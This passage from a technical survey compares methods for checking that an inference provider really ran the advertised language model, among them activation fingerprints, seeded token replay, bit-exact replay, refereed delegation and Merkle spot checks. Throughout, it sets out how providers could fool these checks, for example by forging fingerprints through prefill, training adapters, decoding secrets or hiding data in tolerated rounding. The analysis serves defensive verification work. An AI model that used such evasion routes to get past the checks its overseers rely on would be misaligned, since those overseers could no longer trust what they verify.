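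Customers can abuse the tolerance too. If they pay only for replies that pass the check, they have a reason to search for prompts on which different computers' results differ unusually widely even when no one cheats. A failed check then gets them a free reply and damages the provider's reputation. Ong and colleagues raise this possibility but don't expect such abuse to be easy. A verifier could guard against it by rerunning the disputed prompt on two kinds of GPU. If those two results differ by as much as the disputed ones, the failed check isn't evidence that the provider cheated.

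### Forging a fingerprint

A fingerprint is easier for a provider to fake than a whole hidden state, because only 128 activations count and 38 of their exponents can be wrong. Ong and colleagues think a smaller model is unlikely to imitate either a fingerprint or a full recording successfully, but they did not test the scheme against an opponent who was trying to fool it.

Baser and colleagues designed attacks to find changes that alter the reply but move each activation of the last hidden state by at most a small amount $\epsilon$. If the gap between the 128th and 129th largest activations is more than $2\epsilon$, the same 128 stay at the top and the fingerprint barely changes, whatever happened in earlier layers. One group of attacks adds noise to the weights of a chosen layer, and another swaps names or adjectives in the text. The researchers' own scheme, which also audits intermediate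 layers, did 12% better than TOPLOC on the noise attacks and 48% better on the altered text.

They also tried three ways a provider could save computation. TOPLOC caught 97% of cases in which the provider skipped layers, 73% in which it replaced weight matrices with low-rank approximations, and 62% in which it used 4-bit arithmetic while claiming 16-bit. Its overall detection rate in the main comparison was 82.59%.

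These figures deserve some caution because they come from the designers of a competing scheme, and the same comparison gives a detection rate of 0% for full raw activations. TOPLOC computes its fingerprints from those activations, so a verifier who has them could compute the same fingerprints and detect at least as many cheats. Ong and colleagues missed no cheats when they compared the full activations.

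The 62% also looks low compared with the results of Karvonen and colleagues, who detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from a small number of TOPLOC-fingerprinted tokens. The difference could be because Baser and colleagues, unlike Karvonen and colleagues, let the attacker choose which layers to degrade, so part of the model could stay intact, and kept TOPLOC's fixed thresholds. A verifier would be unwise to rely on those thresholds if the provider knows them.

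### SVIP: checking without running the model

TOPLOC is of little use to a customer who can't run the model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SVIP*, replace the recomputation with small trained networks. Their scheme needs a platform, such as a marketplace for computing power, that both trains these networks and stands between customers and providers. A check works as follows:

1. The platform gives the customer a secret of 48 bits. The provider receives only an encoded form of it.
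2. The provider runs the prompt through the advertised model and feeds the last hidden states, together with the encoded secret, into a small transformer with four layers. This network condenses them to 1,024 numbers, about 4 KB, which the provider sends to the customer.
3. The customer passes those numbers through another small network, which outputs a predicted label of 128 numbers.
4. The customer computes the correct label directly from the prompt and the secret, using a labelling network, and accepts if the two labels are close enough.

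The platform trains the networks to predict the correct labels from the advertised model's hidden states. Hidden states from a different model follow a different pattern, so the networks predict the wrong labels for them.

The label has to depend on the prompt, or the provider could save one genuine set of hidden states and send it every time. It also has to depend on a secret, because otherwise the provider could compute the correct label and search for 1,024 numbers that produce it. When Sun and colleagues tried this search on a version without secrets, it succeeded 99.90% of the time.

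They tested five advertised models on 10,000 real chat prompts, each with 30 random secrets. The substitutes were six older models with at most seven billion parameters.

| Advertised model | Honest checks rejected | Substitutes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 4.41% | 1.75–2.44% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 3.47% | 0.00% |
| OPT-30B | 3.42% | 0.33–0.83% |
| Falcon-40B | 3.02% | 0.00–0.01% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.13% | 0.81–2.07% |

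Sun and colleagues call the rejection of an honest provider a false negative, though most other work in this field would call it a false positive. The platform deliberately sets the threshold so that about 5% of honest checks fail. A single failed check is therefore weak evidence of cheating, and the customer has to combine many checks. If both error rates are below 5%, the chance of a wrong verdict after 30 checks is under one in 100,000.

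That calculation assumes that the provider either always cheats or never does. If it substitutes Llama 2 7B for Llama 3.1 70B on only a tenth of requests, it will pass about 87% of checks, compared with 97% for an honest provider. Telling these apart reliably takes well over 30 checks. The substitutes were also different, smaller models, which are much easier to catch than an 8-bit copy of the advertised model.

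SVIP takes very little computation to run. For Llama 2 13B, it added 1.7 milliseconds of work for the provider and 5.6 milliseconds for the customer, whose networks needed 1.4 GB of GPU memory. The platform has more work to do because it must train a new set of networks for each model. Training takes less than an hour and a half on one GPU, but the platform must repeat it from time to time because providers can learn to defeat the networks.

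One way to do so is to train an adapter, a network that converts a cheaper model's hidden states into an imitation of the advertised model's. An attacker needed more than 400 examples under a single secret before the adapter passed half the checks when the advertised model was Llama 2 13B, and 600 to 800 when it was Llama 3.1 70B. Sun and colleagues therefore replace each secret after 400 to 600 prompts. The result is also relevant to TOPLOC, because it shows that a few hundred examples can be enough to imitate a condensed version of the hidden states, at least when the verifier's check is itself a trained network.

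A provider can also pose as a customer, collect pairs of secrets and their encoded forms, and train a network on them to decode other customers' secrets. The attack recovered nothing with 10,000 pairs, but with 200,000 it recovered between 12% and 40% of new secrets, depending on the model. Sun and colleagues count a model as secure while this rate stays below half, and on that basis they estimate that the platform can handle 80 to 120 million prompts before it has to retrain. This standard is lenient from a customer's point of view, because at a rate of 40% a provider could fake the checks of two customers in five.

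SVIP depends on trust in the platform, which knows every secret and could help a favoured provider pass. Sun and colleagues compare the platform's role to that of the certificate authorities that vouch for websites. The comparison is fair, but SVIP protects customers from providers and not from the platform, a marketplace that earns money from both.

### Replies drafted by a cheaper model

Another weakness of SVIP is that the hidden states it measures come from the prompt alone. A provider can run the prompt through the advertised model once, send a genuine vector, and then generate the entire reply with a model that needs less compute.

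TOPLOC closes that gap by taking fingerprints during the reply. The cheap model's own activations would fail the check, but a provider can get genuine fingerprints, just as it can get genuine recordings, by running the finished draft through the advertised model in one prefill. These fingerprints may even match the verifier's activations more closely than an honest provider's would, because the verifier also uses prefill, whereas an honest provider decodes token by token. The verifier cannot treat an unusually close match as suspicious, because an honest provider with hardware similar to the verifier's would produce one too.

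Going by the timings above for a single reply from Llama 2 13B, this replaces 10.2 seconds of generation with about 81 milliseconds of prefill plus the lower-compute model's running time. Karvonen and colleagues describe activation fingerprints as evidence that someone could reconstruct the activations from the text, not that the model generated the text.

Singh (2025), in *LOGIC*, calls cheap decoding the main attack on networks that let anyone contribute a GPU. Singh works at Inference.net, which runs such a network. The paper incorrectly says that TOPLOC checks only the prompt, but it is right that TOPLOC can miss cheap decoding. In Singh's alternative, the provider sends the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position, compressed to 25–31 bytes per token. The verifier recomputes the probabilities at ten random positions in the reply and compares the two sets with a statistical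 test.

In an experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, where the pass mark on this test was 0.95, honest providers scored above 0.999, an FP8 version of the model scored about 0.15 and a 1B model scored about 0.006. These results assume that a dishonest provider reports the substituted model's own probabilities. As with TOPLOC, a dishonest provider can pass LOGIC's test by running the finished text through the advertised model and reporting that model's probabilities, which is the gap Singh criticises.

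*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and learns from its successes. Outside contributors generated the practice answers on their own GPUs and sent each one with TOPLOC fingerprints, which a trusted machine could check. They were rewarded for valid work and penalised for invalid work. Computing the fingerprints on the CPU while the GPU kept running the model reduced generation speed by only about 1%. Because contributors did not know which answers the company would check, it could leave some unchecked and still give them a reason to be honest.

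Jaghouar and colleagues added a test for answers drafted by a smaller model. The verifier looks up the probability that the real model gives to each token in the answer. When the real model generated the text, most of these probabilities are close to 1, and lower values are progressively rarer. A smaller model sometimes picks tokens that the real model considers very unlikely, which produces a second cluster near 0. A related check catches contributors who stop early to save work. An answer must either reach the maximum length or finish with the model's end marker, and the marker must have had a probability above 0.1.

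Both checks are sensible but imperfect. When the real model gives an end marker a probability of 0.05, it still chooses it about one time in twenty, and the check then rejects a valid answer. A cheating provider has already run its text through the real model, so it can see every suspicious token before submitting the text, replace the worst ones and keep the rest of the draft. Karvonen and colleagues exploited a similar weakness by adjusting the sampling temperature of a quantized model until its average token probabilities looked normal, which reduced detection by that measure to near chance. The test in INTELLECT-2 uses the whole distribution rather than its average, so it would be harder to satisfy in this way, but the provider can still choose among many plausible texts.

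Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), which announces a later project, says that the original TOPLOC could not detect changes in how a provider chooses tokens, including when the provider feeds arbitrary text through the model. It introduces a second version for models too large for one contributor's GPU, so several contributors each run one stage. If a result fails, the verifier replays the fingerprints stage by stage to find the first faulty machine and withhold its reward.

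TOPLOC v2 verifies the choice of tokens by making the random sampling reproducible. The provider and verifier generate the same random numbers, so the verifier can work out which token the advertised model should have produced at each position, allowing for rounding. Text drafted with less computation would then have to match those particular tokens rather than just be plausible.

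## Replaying a computation and checking its tokens

A reply is evidence of how the provider computed it, as long as the verifier can reproduce the random choices used to generate it. The provider stores only the prompt, the reply, the sampling settings and the seed, and the verifier recomputes everything else. The seed is one number per request, so this record takes up hardly more space than the text.

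### Seeded sampling

Karvonen and colleagues describe how the serving program vLLM chooses each token:

1. It discards unlikely tokens. A "top-k" filter keeps the $k$ highest scores, and a "top-p" filter keeps the leading tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$.
2. It uses the seed to generate a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for each token $i$, and converts it into $g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$, known as Gumbel noise.
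3. It multiplies the noise by the temperature $T$, adds it to the token's score $\ell_i$, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$t = \arg\max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i)$$

This rule picks each token with exactly the probability that the standard formula gives it. Suppose three words have scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.2, which give probabilities of 56%, 34% and 9% at temperature 1. If the seed produces noise of 0.1, 0.9 and −0.4, the totals are 2.1, 2.4 and −0.2, and the server picks the second word. If the verifier's rounding gives scores of 2.01, 1.49 and 0.2, its totals with the same noise are 2.11, 2.39 and −0.2, and it picks the same word.

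Both machines add identical noise, so they can disagree only when rounding reverses the order of the two highest totals. With two candidates, the fraction of seeds that cause this equals the difference between the probabilities the two machines assign to either word. If rounding moves a word from 60% to 59%, one seed in a hundred changes the choice. For a small error $\epsilon$ in the gap between the scores, the chance is about $p(1-p)\epsilon/T$, where $p$ is the first word's probability and $T$ is the temperature. An error of 0.03 at temperature 1 changes the choice 0.75% of the time if the words are equally likely, but only 0.03% of the time if one has a probability of 99%. *MarginGate* (2026), which studied how batching changes replies, also found that the changes were mostly swaps among the leading candidates.

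Once the two machines choose different tokens, though, they continue different texts. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) compared greedy replies from a model that processed one token per pass with replies from the same model checking four at a time. The replies diverged on 32% of 150 prompts by the 64th token and on 60% by the 128th. The verifier therefore prefills the provider's text instead of generating its own, and at each position computes which token would be selected using the seed and the provider's earlier tokens. Discrepancies don't build up as long as the text stays the same. In *MarginGate*'s tests of five models, the keys and values in the final layer showed no measurable drift before the first different token.

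Karvonen and colleagues measured how often the provider's token was the one the verifier expected:

| Provider's run | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same GPU type and software | 99% | 99% | over 99% |
| Different GPU type | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Different software library | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| 8-bit key-value cache | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 92% | 93% |
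| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

Even with the wrong seed, at least three in four tokens match, because one token is usually so likely that the noise doesn't change the choice. Those positions provide little evidence of how the provider ran the model, so the verifier needs many tokens to get enough positions where the choice was close.

### Scoring the reported tokens

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", is the method that Karvonen and colleagues published in November 2025. Its first form, Token-DiFR, measures how far each reported token falls short of the one the verifier expected. If $t^*$ is the provider's token and $\ell$ the verifier's scores, then

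$$\delta = \max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

The score is zero when the tokens match. In the example above, reporting the first word would give a score of 2.39 − 2.11 = 0.28. Rounding might explain that score, but it is very unlikely to explain the 2.59 that the third word would give. A token that the verifier's own filters discard would score infinity, so the verifier caps all scores. It then averages them over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs.

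For Llama 3.1 8B, 99% of tokens in honest runs scored zero to two decimal places. With 4-bit weights, 1% of tokens scored above 1.04, and with the wrong seed, 1% scored above 5.58.

The experiments used 2,000 chat prompts for each of the three models, with replies of up to 512 tokens. Besides testing the deviations in the table above, the researchers raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 and simulated a bug that chose 1% of tokens at random from the top 2 or top 32 candidates. The next table covers Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check. It gives the smallest tested number of tokens at which the AUC exceeded 0.99 with false alarms held below 1%. The last column is for DiFR's second form, which compares activations.

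| Deviation | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 100 | not detected |
| 4-bit weights | 1,000 | 4 |
| 8-bit key-value cache | 10,000 | 16 |
| Temperature 1.1 | not detected with 10,000 | not detected |

The paper's headline figures for detecting 4-bit weights are lower, at 300 and 2 tokens, because they use an AUC calculated over all false-alarm rates. Under the stricter measure, those sample sizes give 0.977 and 0.985. Llama 3.1 8B was easier to check, with Token-DiFR needing 100 to 500 tokens to detect the wrong seed or 4-bit weights, and 1,000 to 5,000 to detect an 8-bit cache.

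The temperature change went undetected because the honest baseline included two GPU types, whose differences were as large as the effect of the change. When the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. Averaging also hid the bug that picked between the top two candidates. When the researchers set all but the most extreme 0.01% of scores to zero before averaging, they detected the bug perfectly with 10,000 tokens. A verifier can compute several such statistics from the same scores with little extra computation.

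Ten thousand tokens is about twenty long replies, so Token-DiFR mostly tests a provider's traffic as a whole. If a provider cheats on a tenth of its replies, the average score rises a tenth as much, and the verifier needs roughly a hundred times as many tokens to detect the cheating.

Unlike activation fingerprints, Token-DiFR can expose a reply drafted by a cheaper model. With a fixed seed, the advertised model would have written one particular text, except where candidate tokens nearly tie, and the cheaper model's draft will differ from it. Karvonen and colleagues did not test a smaller model, but they did detect a 4-bit copy of the original, which imitates it much more closely than a smaller model would. The seed must be fixed before generation so that the provider cannot search for one that fits its text.

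A provider could correct a smaller model's draft wherever the advertised model would have chosen differently. This is speculative decoding, a legitimate technique in which the advertised model checks every drafted token. Karvonen and colleagues did not test DiFR with speculative decoding, but they propose that the server record whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement for a rejected one, or an extra token added after a fully accepted draft. The verifier would then replay both models.

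Greedy decoding (temperature 0) uses no noise, so a customer can check an open model in this setting without the provider's cooperation. In November 2025 the researchers sent 2,000 prompts to each of five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's scores fell between those of the 16-bit model and a version with an 8-bit cache, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of the 8-bit model it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their divergence. A provider could pass such an audit by serving the genuine model only at temperature 0. Checking ordinary traffic requires the provider to accept or disclose seeds and to say exactly how it samples.

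### Comparing projected activations

The second form, Activation-DiFR, replaces the choice of the largest activations in TOPLOC with a random projection. The provider and verifier use a shared seed to generate the same matrix $P$, with $k$ rows and as many columns as the activation vector has entries. The provider sends $f = Pa$, where $a$ is its activation vector, and the verifier computes $\hat f = P\hat a$ from its own vector $\hat a$. The score is the distance between them:

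$$d = \lVert f - \hat f \rVert_2$$

The rows of $P$ are random directions at right angles to one another. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such a projection roughly preserves distances between vectors if $k$ is large enough. The experiments used $k$ from 1 to 64 on vectors with at least 2,000 entries. The provider could also skip some tokens to save space.

The table shows how many bytes per token each method needed to detect an 8-bit key-value cache with a false-alarm rate below 1%. TOPLOC's figure is in brackets.

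| AUC | Llama 3.1 8B, same GPU type | Qwen3-30B-A3B, same GPU type | Qwen3-30B-A3B, different GPU types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.13 (0.22) | 0.16 (0.31) | 1.44 (7.25) |
| 0.99 | 0.22 (0.41) | 0.22 (0.44) | 2 (14.5) |
| 0.999 | 0.31 (0.63) | 0.28 (0.56) | 7.25 (32) |
| 0.9999 | 0.38 (0.75) | 0.38 (0.75) | 30 (54) |

Activation-DiFR needed about half as many bytes on matching hardware, and as little as a seventh on different hardware. This is probably because every projected number depends on all the activations, so changes outside the largest 128 also affect it. The researchers count one byte per projected number, so a provider who sends 16-bit numbers would use twice as many bytes.

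Activations give evidence at every token, even when both sides choose the same one, so checking activations at 16 tokens can give as much evidence as checking 10,000 tokens alone. But activations can't be used to check the seed, the temperature or which model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues recommend checking both tokens and activations for critical applications.

### Replaying a run bit for bit

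Both forms of DiFR tolerate rounding differences. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, a paper listed at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, shows that this is often unnecessary. Ordinary serving software on NVIDIA GPUs gives exactly the same activations every time if the verifier recreates the conditions that determine the order of additions. The provider has to record:

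- the type of GPU;
- the exact weights, in the format it serves;
- how it splits the model across GPUs, separately for prefill and decode;
- the versions of its software, including any custom kernels;
- the batch size of every forward pass.

Only the batch size changes constantly, and the server can record it as one integer per pass, shared by every request in the batch. A server that mixes prefill and decode in the same pass must also record each request's phase and length. To reproduce the tokens as well as the activations, the verifier needs the sampling settings and seed.

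Cankaya ran a 1,134-token prompt ten times on each of seven GPU types, at three batch sizes, and repeated runs matched bit for bit. Two versions of the A100 agreed exactly, as did two versions of the H100 and the H200, but different chip designs gave different results. One software update changed nothing on the A100, while an older one shifted the hidden states by 1% to 5%.

The exception was a kernel used for some models with integer weights. Its parallel threads add to the same total in whatever order they finish, so its results varied from run to run. Switching to another kernel for the same weights fixed this for Qwen3-8B.

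Other customers' text never affected the result in these tests, so a verifier could fill the rest of a batch with dummy requests and keep those customers' prompts private. This may not work for every mixture-of-experts model, because the other requests in a batch can influence which experts process a token, as Karvonen and colleagues point out. For such models, the provider would have to record whole batches.

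The verifier does not need the same GPU either. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how four types of NVIDIA GPU round numbers. It matched every bit of a complete forward pass of Qwen3-4B on an A100 for texts of 32 and 250 tokens, and of single layers for texts of thousands of tokens. For a 100-token text on an H100, it got 37.9% of the outputs of one matrix multiplication wrong because NVIDIA's library had switched to a proprietary kernel. The program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the largest models.

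Exact replay makes the check pass or fail, with no tolerance that could let a slightly coarser model pass. It also makes ordinary hashes useful again. A 32-byte hash of the last hidden state at the end of a long text covers all the earlier computation that contributed to it.

An exact check can also detect things that a tolerant one misses. When Cankaya replayed runs on a different GPU type, using the wrong attention kernel produced differences 5 to 10 times as large as those from the hardware alone. Using the wrong batch size produced differences only 1.03 to 1.08 times as large, an increase too small to notice. A provider that reports batches of 8 but runs batches of 16 could be using half of each batch for undeclared work, and an exact replay could expose this. It would sometimes fail, because some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and in prefill the batch size stopped affecting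 the results above about 4,000 tokens.

Exactness should also make it harder to pass off text from a model that needs less compute. Prefill and decode usually round differently, so a quick prefill of the finished text would not reproduce the hash of a genuine decode. For the same reason, a verifier who uses a GPU has to repeat the decode passes instead of using the faster prefill, so each check takes several times as much GPU time.

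Providers can avoid recording batch sizes by using kernels whose results don't depend on them. *CoRun* (2026) does this by padding requests to fixed shapes. With seeded sampling, each of three models gave identical tokens and probabilities for all 32 test prompts whether a prompt ran alone or in a batch of 32, although the replies were only eight tokens long. The drawback, Cankaya notes, is that the outputs then contain no evidence of the batch size.

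### Settling a dispute between two providers

A customer who cannot run the model can send the same job to two providers and compare the answers. If the answers differ, a referee has to find out which is wrong without repeating the whole job. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts a cryptographic method for this, called refereed delegation, to neural networks. The referee needs little computing power and can be the customer.

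The providers first narrow the dispute to one step, which for a language model's reply would be one forward pass. Each provider sends the referee hashes of its state at intervals, and the referee finds the first interval where the hashes differ. The providers rerun that interval with more frequent hashes, and repeat until a single step remains. With 20 hashes per round, each provider reruns less than 6% of the job.

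Each provider then lists hashes for every operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication, along with its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and settles the dispute according to what differs:

- If the operation itself differs, the referee checks it against the model's specification.
- If an input differs, the referee traces it to its source. For a weight, the honest provider can supply a Merkle proof that it belongs to the agreed starting state. For an intermediate tensor, the referee looks at the output of an earlier operation on which both providers agreed.
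- If only the output differs, the referee obtains the inputs and recomputes that one operation.

Arun and colleagues estimate that the last case takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

The guarantee holds only if at least one provider is honest. Two dishonest providers who return the same wrong answer cause no dispute, and if they return different wrong answers, the referee still accepts one of them. The customer therefore needs providers who are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, as two that rent from the same data centre might.

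Honest providers' results must also match to the last bit, or one of them will be blamed for a rounding difference. Arun and colleagues' library, RepOps, computes the entries of a matrix product in parallel but adds the terms of each entry in a fixed order. On an A100, this made inference 58% slower for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 98% slower for one with 8 billion. Two providers running the larger model would together use about four times the computation of one ordinary run. These slowdowns are relative to ordinary 32-bit inference. RepOps supports only 32-bit arithmetic, so the slowdown relative to normal 16-bit serving is larger. RepOps also works only on a single GPU. Even so, it takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof, which Arun and colleagues estimate requires more than 10,000 times as much computation as the run being proved.

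### Hashing a whole data centre's traffic

Replay can also test whether a data centre did only the work it declared, which matters for possible international agreements on AI. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that hash all data entering and leaving the data centre. The verifier keeps the hashes and the provider keeps the data.

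They estimate the storage for 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, or 200 million tokens a second in total. They assume the wasteful case in which each token travels in its own packet, with about 200 bytes of formatting, and gets its own 32-byte hash. In a year this comes to:

$$2\times10^8 \times 3.15\times10^7 \times 32 \approx 2.0\times10^{17}\ \text{bytes} = 200\ \text{PB of hashes}$$

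$$2\times10^8 \times 3.15\times10^7 \times 200 \approx 1.26\times10^{18}\ \text{bytes} = 1{,}260\ \text{PB of data}$$

At €500 for a 28 TB disk, one copy of the data would cost about €22.5 million, which is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre by the paper's estimate. The hashes would add about €3.6 million. For the same number of tokens, the last hidden states of even a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, would take up about 52,000 petabytes (PB), where 1 PB is 1,000 TB.

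The estimate leaves out prompts as negligible, which is a little optimistic. Cankaya cites usage data with about nine prompt tokens for each reply token, and at four bytes per token, the prompts would add about 18%. But storing only the text of the replies, without the formatting, would cut the data from 1,260 PB to about 25 PB, and grouping 150 packets under one hash would cut the hashes to 1.3 PB. Larger groups require more recomputation per check. If a group of 150 packets contains a whole 120-token reply and the first 30 tokens of another, the provider has to supply both prompts and the verifier has to replay both replies.

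Replaying all the traffic would require a second data centre, so the verifier checks a random sample. Cankaya estimates the computing power needed to replay a daily sample of 3,200 requests, each 6,000 tokens long, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Checking this sample would have a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports one record in a thousand. Three server processors could keep up with the raw arithmetic, but at least thirty would be needed if the program also had to imitate GPU rounding.

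A verifier has to replay the sample exactly to stop a provider from smuggling out the results of hidden work. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a check that tolerates some mismatch lets a provider hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs at full use could leak a terabyte this way in under three days.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how rival governments might carry out the replay. The data stays in an isolated room inside the provider's data centre. At least three computers, including one trusted by the provider, one by the verifier and one by a third party, check the data against the hashes and recompute the sample. They release a result only if they agree. Each computer can use an untrusted GPU for the heavy arithmetic, because the GPU isn't given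 the claimed answer and so cannot simply repeat it.

Under this proposal, a provider fails outright if it cannot produce data that matches a hash. A recomputation that gives a different result only starts an investigation, since the cause could be a false record, a different workload or a technical fault. Cankaya does not resolve how rival governments would agree on the cause. Much of a data centre's traffic, such as remote logins and file transfers, also doesn't come from running a model, and it is unclear how much of it anyone could replay.

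## Committing to a recording and opening a random sample

A verifier who replays a sample of requests still has to recompute each of them from start to finish. It can do less work by checking randomly chosen parts of a single computation. The provider keeps its trace, sends a short commitment to it, and later reveals only the parts that the verifier asks for:

1. While running the model, the provider saves the tensors at the boundaries between layers.
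2. It hashes each tensor, arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree, and sends the 32-byte root with the reply.
3. The verifier picks a part of the trace at random, such as layer 12.
4. The provider sends the input and output of layer 12, along with the hashes that link them to the root.
5. The verifier checks the hashes, runs layer 12 on the revealed input, and compares the result with the revealed output.

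The verifier must also check that the first tensor comes from the customer's prompt and that the last one produces the reply the customer received. Otherwise the provider could commit to a genuine trace of some other conversation.

The provider must send the root before the verifier chooses which layer to check. If the provider knew the verifier would check layer 12, it could generate the reply with a smaller model, make up an input for layer 12, run only that layer of the promised model, and hand over the matching input and output. In a 32-layer model, running one layer takes about a thirty-second of the full computation. Once the provider has sent the root, it can no longer replace the tensors, so it needs to have run every layer the verifier might pick.

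### The chance of catching a false part

Call a part false if running the advertised model on its input does not give its output. If a share $f$ of the parts is false, a randomly chosen part passes with probability $1-f$, and $k$ independently chosen parts all pass with probability $(1-f)^k$. The verifier therefore catches the provider with probability

$$P = 1-(1-f)^k$$

Suppose a provider falsifies half the parts, perhaps by running every other layer in 4-bit arithmetic. A verifier who opens one random part catches the provider half the time, and one who opens seven does so 99.2% of the time. If only 1% of the parts are false, the verifier catches the provider 6.8% of the time with seven openings and 63% of the time with 100, and needs 459 to reach 99%. The size of the trace doesn't affect these rates if the share of false parts stays the same.

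The formula allows the verifier to pick the same part twice. If it never does, its chances are slightly better. With $N$ parts, of which $b$ are false, Jin and colleagues give the probability as

$$P = 1-\binom{N-b}{k}\bigg/\binom{N}{k}$$

In their example, 100 of 1,000 parts are false and the verifier opens 10, so the chance of finding a false part is about 65% under either formula. The choice of formula matters when there are few parts. Llama 3.1 8B has only eight when divided into blocks of four layers. If one is false, opening all eight will certainly find it, but the simpler formula gives a 66% chance.

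A verifier who opens one of a reply's eight blocks at random has a 12.5% chance of catching a single false block. If the provider falsifies one block in every reply, the chance of catching at least one rises to 99% within 35 replies.

A provider who cheats to save money has to falsify many parts, because it pays the full cost of every part it computes honestly. To estimate the penalty needed to deter this, suppose an honest reply costs the provider $C$, all parts cost the same, and the verifier opens one random part in a share $s$ of replies. If the provider falsifies a share $f$ of the parts, it saves at most $fC$ per reply and faces an expected penalty of $sfD$, where $D$ is the penalty for being caught. Cheating therefore loses money whenever $sD$ is greater than $C$, whatever the value of $f$. If a reply costs one cent and the verifier checks one reply in a thousand, any penalty above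 $10 is enough. The calculation does not cover a provider who wants to change the answer and is willing to pay for the full computation.

### VeriSplit and the trouble with exact hashes

*VeriSplit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early form of the method, designed for household devices. A security camera with a weak processor passes its neural network to a games console or PC in the same home, which another company may have made. That machine returns the result with a commitment to its intermediate values. The camera later repeats a few of the computations and compares the results, so checking doesn't delay the answer. Handing over the work cut the time per inference by 28% to 83%, depending on the devices and which protections were on.

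One of those protections hides the camera's pictures. Before sending an input $x$ to a layer with weights $W$, the camera adds a random mask $\epsilon$. It then subtracts $W\epsilon$, which it computed in advance, from the result. Each mask works only once, and for only one layer because the operations between layers are not linear.

VeriSplit keeps the model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which preserves its accuracy but conflicts with exact hashes. The camera and the console have different processors, which may add numbers in different orders. The camera's recomputed tensor can then differ from the console's in the last few digits, which makes its hash completely different from the one in the tree. Ong and colleagues object to the scheme because an honest console would then look like a cheating one.

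Jin and colleagues avoid the problem by having the verifier use hashes only to check whether the tensors the provider reveals are the ones it committed to. Rounding doesn't affect this check, because the revealed tensors are copies of the same bytes. The verifier then recomputes the output and compares the numbers within a tolerance, so the provider has to store the tensors as well as their hashes.

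### Following one path through the network

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check individual activations instead of whole layers. In a simple network, each activation $a_j$ is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, passed through a fixed function $\phi$:

$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}a_i\Big)$$

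The verifier picks a random activation in the output layer. The provider reveals it, along with all the activations that feed into it and the weights that connect them, and the verifier checks the equation that relates them. The verifier then picks one of those input activations at random and repeats the check on it, continuing back to the prompt. The verifier does not need a copy of the model, because the provider proves that the revealed weights match a commitment published when training ended.

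Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking isolated activations anywhere in the network. They found that when one model replaces another, the differences typically appear only in later layers, so a check in an early layer would probably miss the replacement. Checking a path from output to input covers every layer, including the later ones.

The scheme was timed on Llama-2-7B with a consumer graphics card, using a trace of 192 tensors, each with 64 rows of 4,096 numbers. Committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, and verification took 12.44 milliseconds. The revealed activations take up 3.14 MB, the size of one row from each tensor at four bytes per number. Compression reduces this to 1.6 MB, and the Merkle hashes add 0.1 MB. Including the weights doubles the total to about 3.4 MB. On the same machine, the zkLLM system took 388 seconds to produce a full cryptographic proof.

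The 3.4 MB figure is probably too low for a complete check of a transformer. One row per tensor is enough to check a matrix multiplication, but an attention output depends on the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Checking that output would require more rows, and their number would grow with the length of the text.

Revealing weights is also a problem for a closed model. If each path exposes about 800,000 of the 7 billion weights, fewer than 10,000 non-overlapping paths could reveal the whole model. Anchuri and colleagues suggest hiding the numbers on each path with a zero-knowledge proof that covers only that path, which they expect to be faster than proving the whole computation.

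The security argument assumes trace separation, meaning that if two models give sufficiently different outputs for the same input, their traces also differ by at least some minimum amount, except with a small probability $\varepsilon_{sep}$. If the path test accepts a trace this different with probability at most $\varepsilon_{tst}$, then a substitute model passes with probability at most $\varepsilon_{sep}+\varepsilon_{tst}$.

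Part of the assumption is trivial, since two models with different outputs must have different final activations. But a spot check requires widespread differences, and the survey Anchuri and colleagues build on states only that such models must differ at some layer. They therefore measured the differences between two image classifiers, both trained to recognise dogs among other animals. The smallest average difference on any of 176,100 random paths was 0.070. They also compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, whose weights differ from the original's by about 5%. On 25 texts, the average difference rose from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last.

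These results support trace separation, but they do not measure what the verifier checks. The researchers ran both models' activations through the true model's weights and compared the results. A verifier that has not run the model lacks the honest activations, so it can only check whether each claimed activation follows from the claimed activations before it. A substitute with different weights in every layer should fail that check in many places. A quantized copy is a harder case, because its outputs may be too similar to the original's for this argument to apply. Anchuri and colleagues leave quantized models to future work.

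### Commitments made from polynomials

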